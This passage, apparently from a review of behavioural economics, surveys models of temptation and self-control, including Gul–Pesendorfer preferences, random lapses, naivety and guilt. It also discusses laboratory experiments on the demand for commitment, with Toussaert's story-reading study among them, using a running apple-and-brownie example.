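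Gul and Pesendorfer consider it an advantage that their dynamic model gives each menu a single value. The infinite-horizon game between quasi-hyperbolic selves does not, and in some of its equilibria β has no effect on saving. Krusell and colleagues lost part of this advantage when they made temptation forward-looking. They found that in some cases with a large σ, more than one value function solves their equation. According to Lipman and Pesendorfer, Noor later supplied axioms for this version and showed that the equation always has at least one solution.

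Gul and Pesendorfer published a further variant in 2007 that deals with addiction. The more of a drug the person took in the last period, the more weight *v* gets in this one. Past use therefore raises the cost of refusing the drug again without changing what the person would commit to.

### What set betweenness rules out

Suppose there is also a bag of crisps with the same commitment utility as the brownie, 4. A person might well rank {apple} first, {apple, brownie} and {apple, crisps} equal second, and {apple, brownie, crisps} last, because two snacks are harder to cope with than one. Set betweenness rules out this ranking, because a menu that combines two equally good menus must be as good as they are. Dekel and colleagues give the same example with broccoli, chocolate cake and potato chips, and offer two explanations for the ranking.

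The person may not know which craving will strike. Suppose a sweet craving and a salty one are equally likely. The sweet craving gives the brownie a *v* of 7, the salty one gives the crisps a *v* of 7, and every other *v* is 0. With {apple, brownie}, the person gives in and eats the brownie if the craving is sweet, and eats the apple without effort if it is salty, so the menu is worth the average of 4 and 10, which is 7. The menu {apple, crisps} is also worth 7. With {apple, brownie, crisps}, the person gives in whichever craving strikes, so the menu is worth only 4.

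The other explanation is that temptations add up. If the person must resist the brownie and the crisps separately, at a cost of 3 each, the three-item menu is again worth 4 and the smaller ones 7. In this version, though, the person always eats the apple. Dekel and colleagues acknowledge that it also has an awkward implication, since someone who gives in and eats the brownie still incurs a cost of 3 for not eating the crisps. They suggest that guilt, or the effort of a failed attempt to resist, might explain this cost.

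Uncertainty can also explain why people want compromise options. A dieter may prefer a menu of broccoli and frozen yogurt to yogurt alone, and may also want yogurt added to a menu of broccoli and ice cream. In the original model, the first preference means that the dieter will always choose broccoli over yogurt, so adding yogurt to a menu that includes broccoli can't help. A dieter who is strongly tempted only on some days can hold both preferences, because yogurt is a compromise for those days.

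Dekel and colleagues accommodate these cases by replacing set betweenness with two weaker axioms. The first requires every menu to contain an item that the person would like committing to at least as much as facing the whole menu. The second assumes that if adding an option improves a menu, the person sometimes chooses that option. So when the best item on the menu ranks above the added one, the person must strictly prefer committing to that best item to facing the menu. The resulting formula averages over several possible self-control costs but keeps a single *u*. Letting *u* vary too would introduce a desire for flexibility, making it hard to distinguish temptations from changes of mind about what is best.

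Modelling guilt requires a different change. Someone who knows they will eat the brownie may prefer {brownie} to {apple, brownie}, because with no apple there is nothing to feel guilty about. Set betweenness rules this out, because under it adding the apple can't make the menu worse than {brownie}. Kopylov's model, as Lipman and Pesendorfer describe it, adds the term κ max u(x) to the formula, with κ above −1. A negative κ represents guilt about the best item on the menu. With a κ of −0.25 and a *v* of 7 for the brownie, {apple} is worth 7.5, {brownie} is worth 3 and {apple, brownie} is worth 1.5.

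A positive κ represents self-deception. With a κ of 0.25, {apple, brownie} is worth 6.5 and {brownie} is worth 5, so the person would pay for an apple they will not eat. The motivating evidence came from American gyms, where members on monthly contracts paid about $17 a visit when they could have paid $10. Dekel and colleagues describe a related feeling that violates even their own axioms. Frozen yogurt may be more enjoyable when ice cream is on the menu, because passing up the ice cream feels virtuous.

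*Willpower and compromise effect* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren, 2019) treats willpower as a limit instead of a cost. The person chooses the item *x* with the highest *u* among those for which max v(y) − v(x) is no more than their stock of willpower, *w*. With a *w* of 5, they can pass up a brownie with a *v* of 3 but not one with a *v* of 7. Resisting within the limit has no cost. If the person values menus by what they will eat, {apple, brownie} is worth 10 with the first brownie and 4 with the second, and they have no reason to pay for the removal of a brownie they can resist.

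With three options, the limit can produce a compromise. In an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a customer who planned to rent an economy car finds that a mid-size and a luxury car are also available. The three cars have a *v* of 0, 2 and 4, respectively. With a *w* of 3, the customer doesn't have enough willpower to choose the economy car when the luxury one is available, so they take the mid-size. Without the luxury car, they would choose the economy car. No fixed *u* + *v* can produce both choices. The model is an extreme case of convex costs, in which the cost is zero up to *w* and infinite beyond it.

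Masatlioglu and colleagues keep a betweenness axiom but apply it to choices, so what a person picks from two menus combined must rank between what they would pick from each. They work with the person's later choices and ranking of single options rather than rankings of menus, because ranking menus well takes foresight and they wanted to study firms whose customers don't foresee how tempted they will be.

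### One person or two

Gul and Pesendorfer attribute both *u* and *v* to one person. They describe someone who commits never to smoke, and who starts years later when a packet of cigarettes unexpectedly turns up. In a model with several selves, this is a change of preference. Gul and Pesendorfer see no inconsistency, because at every date the person can prefer to be somewhere without cigarettes and also prefer to smoke if cigarettes are there.

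Gul and Pesendorfer insist on this mainly because it keeps claims about welfare testable. If the model implies that a cigarette tax would make a smoker better off, the smoker should choose the tax when offered it, and a smoker's vote against it is evidence that the model is wrong. In a model with several selves, the economist decides whose utility counts, and may recommend a tax that the smoker would reject on any day they could vote on it. Gul and Pesendorfer also doubt that a game is a sensible way to model one person's plans. Players in a game can get stuck in a bad equilibrium because they can't talk to each other, which hardly applies to one person making decisions on different days.

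Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, showed that Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can also represent a costly conflict between a planner and a doer. Fudenberg and Levine note that the basic version of their dual-self model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. In the dual-self version of the lunch example, forgoing a unit of immediate pleasure carries a self-control cost of half a unit. So *v* is half the payoff at lunch, 1 for the apple and 4 for the brownie, and the self-control cost is again 3. One can then read *u* as the planner's utility, *v* as the doer's, and W as the planner's utility minus the cost of overruling the doer.

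Both readings use the same formula, so no choice of menu or lunch can settle which is right. But they differ on how much *v* should count. When the brownie's *v* is 7 and the person gives in, W is 4, which includes nothing for the temptation they satisfied. When they resist, W is lower because of the temptation they frustrated. Anyone who sides with the lunchtime self could fairly ask why frustrating a temptation lowers W when satisfying it doesn't raise W.

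Gul and Pesendorfer can reply that lunchtime choices never contradict W. If the cook offers at lunch to take the brownie away, accepting is just another way of choosing the apple while the brownie is in reach, so a refusal doesn't show that the person is better off with the brownie there. This reply defends the model's consistency but doesn't establish that *u* is the person's better judgement. Dekel and colleagues say that reading *u* as the person's view of what they ought to do is an interpretation, not part of the formal model.

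Treating *u* as a person's real preferences is sometimes unattractive. Lipman and Pesendorfer discuss an experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes in which people could divide $10 with a stranger, or take $9 and leave the stranger with nothing and unaware of the game. Of 40 people, 11 took the $9. Two of them had intended to give nothing, so they gave up a dollar just to avoid the pressure to share. They are resisters like the person at lunch, except that the temptation they avoided was to be generous. A value learner that always took *u* for a person's real preferences would help them cross the street to avoid a beggar, just as it would help them keep away from brownies.

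## Theory: what choices can and cannot tell apart

The values 10, 7 and 4 for {apple}, {apple, brownie} and {brownie} fit both a resister and someone who gives in half the time without strain. Asking about more menus, with other desserts or several at once, wouldn't tell the two apart. *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* (Dekel and Lipman, 2012) proved that for anyone with Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation preferences, there could be a second person, with random lapses and no self-control costs, who ranks every possible menu exactly the same way.

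### How lapses can imitate a cost

In the model with random lapses, the lunchtime self takes whatever it likes best, but the morning self doesn't know how strong the temptation will be. Dekel and Lipman let the lunchtime self maximise *v* + *A* × *u*, where *A* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. When *A* is 0, the lunchtime self considers only temptation. When *A* is 1, it gives commitment utility the same weight as temptation utility. The morning self judges the results by *u* alone, averaged over all values of *A*.

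In the running example, the apple has a *u* of 10 and a *v* of 0, and the brownie has a *u* of 4 and a *v* of 3. At lunch the apple scores 10*A* and the brownie scores 3 + 4*A*. The person eats the apple when *A* is at least 0.5 and the brownie otherwise, so the menu is worth half of 10 plus half of 4, which is 7. Temptation preferences also give the menu a value of 7, calculated as 10 − 3.

A graph of the lunchtime self's best available score against *A* shows why the two always agree. The line starts at 3, the highest *v* on the menu, and ends at 10, the highest *u* + *v*. Its slope at any point is the *u* of the item the person eats there, so it is 4 until *A* reaches 0.5 and 10 after that. Because *A* runs from 0 to 1, the average slope equals the total rise, 10 − 3 = 7. The average *u* of what the person eats is therefore max (*u* + *v*) − max *v*, which is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula.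 The same argument applies to any menu. It is also a standard step in auction theory, where it links a bidder's expected payoff to their chance of winning.

Adding a muffin with a *u* of 7 and a *v* of 2 shows how different the lunches can be. Someone with temptation preferences still eats the apple and resists the brownie, so the menu is worth 7 with or without the muffin. Someone with random lapses eats the brownie when *A* is below one-third, the muffin when it is between one-third and two-thirds, and the apple when it is higher. These outcomes are equally likely, so the menu is worth the average of 4, 7 and 10, which is also 7. The muffin doesn't change the menu's value for this person either, because the gain from replacing a brownie on some days offsets the loss from replacing an apple on others.

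The person with temptation preferences always maximises *u* + *v*, which the other person does only on their best days, when *A* is 1. The first person's self-control cost exactly equals the other's expected loss from lapses.

Lipman and Pesendorfer point out that a similar construction works when resisting gets harder as the menu gets more tempting. The range of *A* then shrinks towards zero on more tempting menus, so lapses become more likely.

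### Which lapses can do it

Some patterns of lapses don't fit a model with self-control costs. Under present bias with a known β, for example, a menu's value jumps when a dessert becomes just tempting enough to cause a lapse. Dekel and Lipman's second theorem shows that a ranking of menus fits a model with self-control costs, possibly of uncertain size, exactly when it fits a model of random lapses in which the strength of temptation varies smoothly and no single strength has positive probability.

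The proof builds on the case already worked out, in which every strength of temptation within some interval is equally likely and the lapses are equivalent to one fixed self-control cost. Any other smooth distribution can be plotted as a curve showing how likely each strength is, and the area under the curve can be cut into thin horizontal strips. Every strength within a strip is equally likely, so each strip corresponds to a self-control cost (or several, if the strip has gaps), and the whole curve corresponds to a lottery over such costs.

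Present bias with an uncertain β can fall on either side of this boundary. Ranking lunches by "now + β × later" is the same as ranking them by "now + *A* × long-run total", with *A* equal to β/(1 − β). Suppose *A* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2, so that β varies between 0 and two-thirds. The person gives in when *A* is below 1, which is half the time, and the menu is worth 7. This person ranks all menus exactly as Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self does when the self-control cost is half a unit per unit of temptation resisted. But at lunch, that long-run self always acts like someone with a β of two-thirds, the most patient value in the range.

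If β is instead equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7, {apple, brownie} is again worth 7, but its value would fall in steps rather than steadily as the dessert became gradually more tempting. An economist could in principle detect the steps, but only with many finely graded desserts and a subject willing to make many choices.

Chatterjee and Krishna (2009), in *A "Dual Self" Representation for Stochastic Temptation*, attribute lapses to an "alter ego" that appears at random and makes the choice. If the alter ego appears half the time whatever is on the menu, {apple, brownie} is worth 7. Replacing the brownie with a doughnut that has the same *u* but a *v* of only 2 leaves the menu's value at 7, because the alter ego, whenever it appears, takes the doughnut. Under temptation preferences, the doughnut menu is worth 8. Asking people about menus can therefore rule out a constant chance of lapsing.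 According to Dekel and Lipman, an earlier version of the model let the chance depend on the menu. That version could reproduce temptation preferences, but the formula linking menus to chances was hard to interpret.

### A contest at lunch

Bénabou and Pycia also derive a one-half chance of lapsing from a contest between a planner and a doer. The doer cares only about *v*, so it gains 3 if the person eats the brownie instead of the apple. The planner cares about *u* + *v*, so it gains 10 − 7 = 3 if the person eats the apple. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Since the stakes are equal, each exerts 0.75 units of effort and wins half the time, which makes the menu worth 7 in the morning. With the doughnut, the doer has 2 at stake and the planner 4, so the doer wins a third of the time and the menu is worth 8, as it should be.

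When the muffin is on the menu, this contest and Dekel and Lipman's construction predict different lunches. In the contest, the planner still fights for the apple and the doer for the brownie, so the person eats each half the time and never eats the muffin. The menu is worth 7 under both models.

Bénabou and Pycia don't subtract the effort from the person's welfare, because in their interpretation the morning self cares only about what the person ends up eating. If the combined effort of 1.5 units counted, the menu would be worth 5.5. Their equivalence therefore depends on assuming that the struggle doesn't matter to the person, whereas in Gul and Pesendorfer's reading it does.

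The contest model is better at explaining the effect of cues. Suppose the smell of baking doubles the effect of the doer's effort. The odds of giving in rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and the value of the menu falls to 6, even though it has the same two items.

### Strain, lapses or both

The 3 units that the person loses when the brownie is on the menu could be all strain, all expected lapses, or a mixture. Dekel and Lipman show that a ranking of menus that fits one self-control cost also fits infinitely many lotteries over costs, each with its own prediction about lunch. Three possibilities for the running example are:

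| Chance of eating the brownie | Expected loss from lapses | Expected loss from strain | Value of {apple, brownie} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

In the middle row, the brownie is irresistible at one lunch in three. At the other two, the person eats the apple at a self-control cost of 1.5. The people in all three rows rank the menus in the same order.

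Removing the brownie is worth 3 units per lunch to each of them. An observer who measured the harm by counting brownies eaten, at 6 units each, would estimate it at 0, 2 and 3 units per lunch, which is correct only for the third person, who feels no strain.

The ranking does determine the chance of lapsing if we assume that there are no self-control costs and that each temptation has the same probability for every menu. Dekel and Lipman prove that only one distribution of temptations then fits the ranking. An economist who makes these assumptions can predict from the ranking alone that the person will eat the brownie at half of all lunches, but the prediction may be wrong if either assumption is false.

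The two accounts can be told apart by observing what people eat for lunch as well as which menus they choose. If two people rank menus identically, the one with lapses will on average eat worse lunches, judged by the standards they held that morning. If they instead eat the same lunches, the one with self-control costs will be keener to commit.

Lunch choices alone cannot separate *u* from *v*, because many pairs of *u* and *v* have the same sum. The apple's total of 10 and the brownie's of 7 could belong to a person with no temptation at all, or to someone who would rather have the brownie (*u* is 10 for the brownie and 4 for the apple) but gives in to pressure to eat healthily (*v* is −3 for the brownie and 6 for the apple). A value learner that saw only what this second person ate could mistake their temptation to eat the apple for a preference for it.

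### What each model predicts

People who ask for a smaller menu usually get it, so nobody sees what they would have chosen from the larger one. Toussaert addressed this problem in a laboratory experiment that recorded how people ranked menus, what they expected to choose and what they then chose. The table shows the same three kinds of data for lunch, where *a* is the apple, *b* is the brownie, ">" means strictly better and "=" means equally good. Everyone in the table predicts their own choices correctly.

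| Model | Menu ranking | Predicted choice | Actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, prefers the apple | {a} = {a, b} > {b} | Apple | Apple |
| Present bias, known β above 0.5 | {a} = {a, b} > {b} | Apple | Apple |
| Present bias, known β below 0.5 | {a} > {a, b} = {b} | Brownie | Brownie |
| Present bias, uncertain β | {a} > {a, b} > {b} | Sometimes each | Sometimes each |
| Temptation preferences, resists | {a} > {a, b} > {b} | Apple | Apple |
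| Temptation preferences, gives in | {a} > {a, b} = {b} | Brownie | Brownie |
| Guilt about giving in | {a} > {b} > {a, b} | Brownie | Brownie |
| Wish for flexibility | {a, b} > {a} and {a, b} > {b} | Sometimes each | Sometimes each |

The row for uncertain β assumes that β could be above or below 0.5. The row for guilt uses the earlier numbers, a *v* of 7 for the brownie and a κ of −0.25. If *v* is 3, a person with the same κ resists, and their row looks like any other resister's. The ranking {a} > {b} > {a, b} doesn't prove guilt either. Lipman and Pesendorfer suggest that someone choosing between a sweet snack and a salty one might prefer having only one of them available, whichever it is, to being torn between the two.

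Someone with temptation preferences who always gives in is indistinguishable at this lunch from someone with strong present bias. Neither feels any strain, so it matters little which model is right until they face a weaker temptation.

A more serious difficulty is that fear of regret can produce the same row as costly resistance. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe a model by Sarver in which people choose before they know their own tastes and may later learn that another option would have been better. Suppose the apple is always worth 10, while the brownie is worth 16 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 4. If each unit of missed enjoyment causes 2 units of regret, eating the apple when the brownie is also available causes an expected regret of 2 × 6 × ¼ = 3. This person values the apple alone at 10, the menu with both at 7 and the brownie alone at 4. They expect to eat the apple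 and do eat it, but nothing tempts them at lunch. A researcher could try to separate regret from temptation by asking when the discomfort comes, or by making sure the person never learns what the brownie was like.

### What can still mislead

Naive people mispredict their own choices. *Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences* defines naivety by comparing a menu with a commitment to whatever the person will actually choose from it. A sophisticated person finds the two equally good, while a naive one prefers to keep the menu. This works when people care only about what they end up eating. A resister who correctly predicts choosing the apple still prefers {apple} to the full menu, so they don't count as sophisticated under this definition.

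*Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control* (Ahn, Iijima and Sarver, 2020) compares {apple, brownie} with {brownie} instead. For a sophisticated person, adding the apple improves the menu exactly when they will eat it. A naive person may value the addition and then eat the brownie anyway. Suppose someone expects the brownie to have a *v* of 3, but it turns out to be 7. In the morning they value {apple, brownie} at 7 and will give up as much as 3 units to have the brownie removed, although removing it is really worth 6. So naivety about self-control costs can reduce the demand for commitment without eliminating it, whereas a fully naive person with present bias would give up nothing.

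According to Ahn and colleagues, no definition of naivety works for both self-control costs and random choice. Someone might value the menu at 7 and eat the brownie at one lunch in three. If they expected a mixture of strain and lapses, as in the middle row of the earlier table, they predicted correctly. If they expected no strain, they must have expected to give in half the time, which was too pessimistic. If they expected to resist every time at a cost of 3, they were naive. Asking how often they expect to eat the brownie would tell these cases apart, if they answered honestly. The problem is unlikely to be rare, since Le Yaouanq reports an experiment in which many people were at least partly naive.

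Paying for an apple one never eats need not be naivety either. Kopylov (2012), in *Perfectionism and Choice*, traces it to perfectionism.

Uncertainty about future tastes can hide a temptation. Suppose that on half of all days the brownie is the better lunch, worth 13 to the apple's 10, perhaps because the person skipped breakfast. On those days the full menu is worth 13. On the other days it is worth 7, because they have to resist the brownie. The average is 10, the same as {apple} alone, so they gain nothing by removing the brownie, and their ranking of the two menus looks like that of someone who is never tempted.

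*Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (Stovall, 2013) handles such cases by adding a stage between the early decision and the final choice. Suppose the person can phone the cook at eleven, when they know which lunch is better but can't yet smell the brownies. They would choose {brownie} on half the days and {apple} on the rest, for an average value of 11.5. They would give up as much as 1.5 units for the right to phone, which shows that they are tempted as well as uncertain, because without temptation the full menu would already be worth 11.5.

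*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone 2026) uses the demand for commitment and flexibility to study why people who say they value privacy give their data away. The experiment put a price on each, and Cofone concluded that uncertainty about risk, not temptation, explains the behaviour. But a preference for flexibility shows only that flexibility is worth more to the person than commitment. If the brownie were worth 14 on the days when the person skips breakfast, they would prefer the full menu, but they would still have to resist the brownie on all other days.

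People can also want more options because they are unsure what will tempt them, even if they know what is best. Lipman and Pesendorfer give an abstract example that can be applied to snacks. Nuts and dried fruit are each worth 10, and brownies and crisps are each worth 4. On salty days the person takes nuts if they can and otherwise crisps, and on sweet days dried fruit if they can and otherwise a brownie. The menus {nuts, brownie} and {dried fruit, crisps} each lead to a bad snack half the time, so each is worth 7. A menu with all four is worth 10, because it has a healthy answer to either craving. An observer might conclude from the preference for the larger menu that this person has no problem with temptation.

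In experiments like Casari's, switching to the larger, later payment when both dates move further into the future suggests present bias only if the subject's preferences don't depend on the date, as Lipman and Pesendorfer note, citing Noor. Someone whose rent is due this week may take $100 now over $110 later, but prefer the $110 if both payments are a month further away, because they will have been paid by then. They will still prefer the $110 when that month has passed.

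Such a person never changes their mind and has no reason to accept a commitment, even a free one. Like naivety, this could explain why some of Casari's subjects seemed to reverse their choices but turned down a free commitment. To establish a reversal, an experimenter has to ask twice about the same payments, due on the same dates, once well in advance and once when the earlier payment is due.

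## Laboratory experiments that ask people to rank menus

To distinguish people who resist temptation from those who expect occasional lapses, a researcher has to observe what they choose from a menu they would rather have avoided. Toussaert set up such choices in an experiment with 120 subjects at New York University, using curiosity rather than food as the temptation.

### A story during a dull task

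At the start of each session, subjects spent ten minutes writing down something strange or incredible that had happened to them. An assistant took the stories to another room and picked the most entertaining one. The experimenter then opened the envelope containing the winning story in front of the group, glanced at it and looked surprised. Subjects left the lab one at a time and didn't know who had read the story, so they had little chance of hearing it afterwards.

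The main task was to watch a four-digit number that changed every second. At five unpredictable moments, the computer prompted subjects for the last number shown, and each correct answer earned $2. Subjects knew the task could last up to an hour, but it took 45 minutes. Anyone who read the story was paid for only four of the five prompts, picked at random.

Before starting the task, subjects ranked three menus. The first ruled out the story and paid for all five prompts. The second guaranteed the story and paid for four prompts. The third, the open menu, let subjects decide during the task whether to read the story. In the lunch example, skipping the story corresponds to the apple and reading it to the brownie.

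The computer had a 50 percent chance of giving a subject the open menu regardless of their ranking. Otherwise it drew one of the three menus, with a 50 percent chance of the subject's first choice, 30 percent of the second and 20 percent of the third. Subjects therefore had a reason to rank the menus honestly, but someone who ranked the open menu second, as a resister does, still had a 65 percent chance of facing it.

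Some strict rankings in this procedure may really be ties, because a subject who finds two menus equally good loses nothing by ranking one above the other. Toussaert therefore asked subjects what they would give to replace a lower-ranked menu with the next one up. Some chose among prices from 1 cent to 50 cents, and others among one to ten extra minutes on the task.

Finally, subjects predicted whether they would read the story if they had the open menu. Because paying people for correctly predicting their own behaviour gives them a reason to make the prediction come true, Toussaert paid $2 for correctly guessing the choice of another subject with the same ranking, and added an unpaid question about the subject's own likely choice. Eighteen subjects were unsure what they themselves would do. Among the other 102, the two answers agreed for 91.

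### How people ranked the menus

Forty-three subjects, or 35.8 percent, ranked the menus as resisters do. Three subjects, or 2.5 percent, gave the ranking that sophisticated present bias predicts. There are 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so random answers would put about 7.7 percent of subjects in each.

The table shows the main rankings. The last two columns group subjects by their first ranking, made before the payment check. The predictions are the paid guesses about a similar person.

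| Ranking | Fits | Subjects at first | After payment check | Predicted reading | Read, if they had the open menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No story > open > story | Resister | 43 | 28 | 1 of 43 | 1 of 27 |
| No story > open = story | Sophisticated present bias | 3 | 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| No story = open > story | No temptation | 11 | 36 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 8 |
| No story > story > open | Guilt | 8 | 10 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 6 |
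| Open > no story > story | Wish for flexibility | 25 | 13 | 3 of 25 | 2 of 21 |
| Open > story > no story | Wish for flexibility | 9 | 7 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 8 |
| Story > open > no story | Tempted not to read | 5 | 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 4 |

Among subjects who had the open menu, only one of the 27 resisters read the story, compared with 15 of the other 60. The resisters had wanted the story out of reach but predicted that they would leave it alone, and nearly all of them did. Present bias that people know they have cannot produce this combination. Even the three subjects with the present-bias ranking don't fit that model well, since none predicted reading the story and neither of the two who had the open menu read it.

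For the payment check, Toussaert treated a strict ranking as a tie if the subject would pay nothing for the menu they ranked higher, and a tie as a strict ranking if they would pay something for one of the menus. This cut the share of resisters to 23.3 percent. Of the original 43 resisters, 25 would pay to have the story removed and stayed in the group, and three subjects who had first ranked the menus differently joined them. Most of those who left the group moved to the ranking of a person who feels no temptation.

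Beating a random benchmark is not very hard. Someone who doesn't want to read the story might rank "no story" first and "story" last, then put the menu that offers both in the middle without much thought. That would explain why 18 of the 43 resisters wouldn't pay a cent, or work an extra minute, to have the story removed, and why 20 said they weren't even somewhat interested in it. The strictest count keeps only the 60 subjects whose payments matched their rankings throughout. Of those, 25 are resisters, which is 20.8 percent of the full sample and still well above the random benchmark of 7.7 percent.

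The setting may have made present bias look rarer than it is. Subjects ranked the menus and did the task within two hours, which left little time for their preferences to change. The task also demanded constant attention and ended before many people gave in. Toussaert acknowledges both points and suggests that present bias may matter more where people face long delays and many distractions. Naive people with present bias would also see no reason to remove the story, so they would appear in the table as people who feel no temptation. Nearly half of the 16 subjects who read the story hadn't expected to.

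A wish to be consistent with what they had said earlier can't be the main reason subjects resisted, because about a quarter of those with the open menu acted against their predictions. Fear of regret is also a less plausible explanation here than at lunch, because subjects who refused the story never found out what they had missed.

The experiment's main limitation is that it tested only one mild temptation with small stakes. Reading the story cost a subject at most $2, and fewer than one in five of those who could read it did. Toussaert's weight-loss study found a similar distribution of menu rankings for food, but did not observe what people then ate.

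### People who kept an option they didn't expect to use

Twenty-five subjects ranked the open menu first, "no story" second and "story" last. Twenty-two of them predicted that a person with their ranking would not read the story, and of the 21 who had the open menu, only two read it. These results count against the obvious explanation for the ranking, which is that the subjects thought they might want to read the story.

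They didn't value the option much, since only ten of the 25 would pay anything to have the open menu instead of "no story". After the payment check, 13 subjects had this ranking, and five of those predicted reading the story. So the people who would pay for flexibility were less sure they wouldn't use it.

Neither a known present bias nor a self-control cost gives people a reason to keep a temptation they are certain to refuse. Some may have seen a small chance of changing their mind, which would be a reason to keep it but wouldn't show up in a yes-or-no guess. Some may also like to decide for themselves, or enjoy having passed something up. A value learner would be wrong about most of this group if it inferred from a request for more options that the person meant to use them.

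### Performance on the task

If resisting the story took effort, subjects who could read it should have done worse at the task, and they did. Of those with the open menu, 32.2 percent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 51.7 percent of those who had no access to the story. Subjects averaged 3.8 correct answers with the open menu and 4.2 without the story.

The raw comparison is somewhat misleading, because a subject's ranking affected their chance of getting each menu, and subjects who preferred to have the story removed were better at the task anyway. After Toussaert adjusted for this, the gap in perfect scores was 19 percentage points and only marginally significant. Only 29 subjects got the menu without the story, and Toussaert cautions that the study had little power to detect small differences.

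Differences between subjects give some support to a self-control cost. By three of four measures, the open menu significantly reduced the chance of a perfect score among subjects who would have contradicted an earlier ranking or prediction by reading. Among the other subjects, the reductions were smaller and not statistically significant. This difference between the groups did not appear in the number of correct answers.

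The estimated loss is also oddly large. A drop of 0.4 correct answers is worth 80 cents, but resisters would pay only 14 cents on average to have the story removed. Perhaps they didn't foresee how distracting it would be, or perhaps the estimate is too high. Some of the loss may also come from the 16 of 87 subjects with the open menu who read the story.

Lost concentration differs somewhat from the unpleasantness of resisting. It lowers a person's earnings, so an observer could measure it without knowing how resisting feels. If the resisters wanted only to avoid distraction, they had a practical reason to remove the story, and ordinary accounts of their earnings would include the harm.

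### Whether random lapses could explain the results

Dekel and Lipman's equivalence means that the rankings alone can't exclude random lapses. The predictions and choices help, but they can't exclude a small chance of a lapse. Someone who expected to read the story one time in ten would still guess that a similar person wouldn't read it. Only one of the 27 resisters gave in, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 percent.

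The amounts that resisters would pay are also consistent with a small chance of reading the story. Subjects answered about 79 percent of prompts correctly, so losing payment for one prompt meant losing about $1.57. If only money were at stake, a person who expected to read the story 9 percent of the time should pay 14 cents to remove it, which is what the average resister would pay. Toussaert made a similar calculation and found that payments and expected losses were close on average but almost unrelated across individuals.

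The lack of a relationship between expected lapses and payment is the better evidence against random lapses. If people pay for commitment because they might give in, those who think giving in is more likely should pay more. Among the 43 resisters, the 28 who said they were "very unlikely" to read the story would pay 15 cents on average, and the rest would pay 13 cents. If people pay instead to avoid the strain of resisting, those who find the story more enticing should pay more. The 23 resisters with at least some interest in the story would pay 20 cents, and the others 7 cents. Interest still predicted payment after Toussaert accounted for expected lapses.

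These comparisons involve a few cents and about 20 people in each group. Subjects rated their interest after saying what they would pay, so some may have adjusted their rating to fit the amount. Self-control costs explain the resisters' behaviour better than random lapses do, but a small chance of lapsing could still account for part of it.

### Pessimists and resisters

A person who pays for commitment and then turns out not to need it might have been too pessimistic. In *Anticipating preference reversals*, Le Yaouanq (2015) developed a way to measure such errors by comparing the choices people expect to make, inferred from how they value menus, with the choices they actually make. If people care only about what they eat, someone who values {apple, brownie} halfway between {apple} and {brownie} must expect to choose the apple half the time. They are naive if they then choose it less often,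 and pessimistic if they choose it more often.

A resister also values the menu at 7 but eats the apple every day, as they expected to, so the method would classify them as a pessimist. Le Yaouanq proves that self-control costs can explain any apparent pessimism in a choice between two options, except when a person values the menu no more than {brownie} but then sometimes eats the apple. Self-control costs can never explain apparent naivety, because anyone who expects resisting to be unpleasant has more reason to commit.

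To test the method, Le Yaouanq used forgetting instead of temptation. The 171 participants, recruited online, could earn 40 cents a day for ten days by logging on to a website without reminders. Beforehand, they chose between relying on their memory and taking a fixed chance of receiving the 40 cents whether or not they logged on. The computer applied this choice to one day picked at random.

On average, participants' choices implied that they expected to log on between 82 and 86 percent of the time, but they logged on only 58 percent of the time. By this measure, 56 percent were naive, 29 percent sophisticated and 15 percent pessimistic. All but one of the 50 sophisticated participants either logged on every day or never did, as they had predicted. The record covers only ten days, and someone who forgets on the first day may well forget on the other nine. Even after allowing for this, Le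 Yaouanq could reject any share of naive participants below 47 percent.

Remembering to log on involves no temptation, so a self-control cost can't explain pessimism in this experiment. Pessimism was also rare. When Le Yaouanq treated the ten days as independent, only one participant was more pessimistic than chance would explain, compared with 60 who were naive. If people underestimate their self-control just as rarely, the resisters in New York probably wanted something other than protection against lapses that never came. But people may judge their memory and their willpower quite differently.

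Ek and Samahita (2019), in *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, came closer to measuring pessimism about temptation itself. Their subjects did a tedious task with the option of surfing the internet, and said what they would pay to have that option removed. As in New York, chance decided whose choice was carried out, so some people who wanted commitment had to face the temptation. Ek and Samahita report excess demand for commitment. People who exaggerate their risk of giving in would demand more commitment than they need. People who expect to resist but dislike doing so would also appear to demand too much, if the calculation of what they need ignores that dislike. In 2023 they published an online version with YouTube videos as the temptation.

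### Paying to commit, and when

*Temptation and Commitment in the Laboratory* (Houser, Schunk and colleagues, 2017) also used internet surfing as the temptation. In a two-hour session at George Mason University, 108 subjects were asked to count the ones in strings of zeros and ones that appeared every few minutes. After half an hour, a screen offered them three choices. They could stop counting and surf for the rest of the session, commit to counting and never see the offer again, or keep counting for now. The offer came up to 12 times, and subjects knew the schedule in advance. Those who counted to the end earned $15 on top of their $5 for attending, minus any charge for committing.

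When commitment was free, 28.6 percent of subjects chose it, and when it cost $1, 11.5 percent did. Someone who pays a dollar to remove the option of surfing must expect that option to make them worse off. But subjects who committed never faced the offer again, so the experiment can't distinguish people who would have resisted surfing from people with present bias.

The design was meant to test whether self-control gets harder with use. If every refusal takes the same effort, a person who is going to commit should do so at the first screen, since waiting only adds more refusals. If the first few refusals are easy and later ones are hard, waiting can make sense, as Fudenberg and Levine showed in their model with a stock of cognitive resources. Of the 32 subjects who committed, 22 did so at the first screen and 10 later.

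Houser and colleagues conclude that the delays fit a rising cost of self-control. They note that 37 percent of subjects first resisted and later either committed or gave in. But that figure includes 25 people who began surfing in the second part of the session, when they had nothing left to earn by counting. That leaves only the ten late commitments as evidence for a rising cost, and some of those subjects may have committed late because they had only then discovered how bored they were. The half-hour of counting beforehand makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

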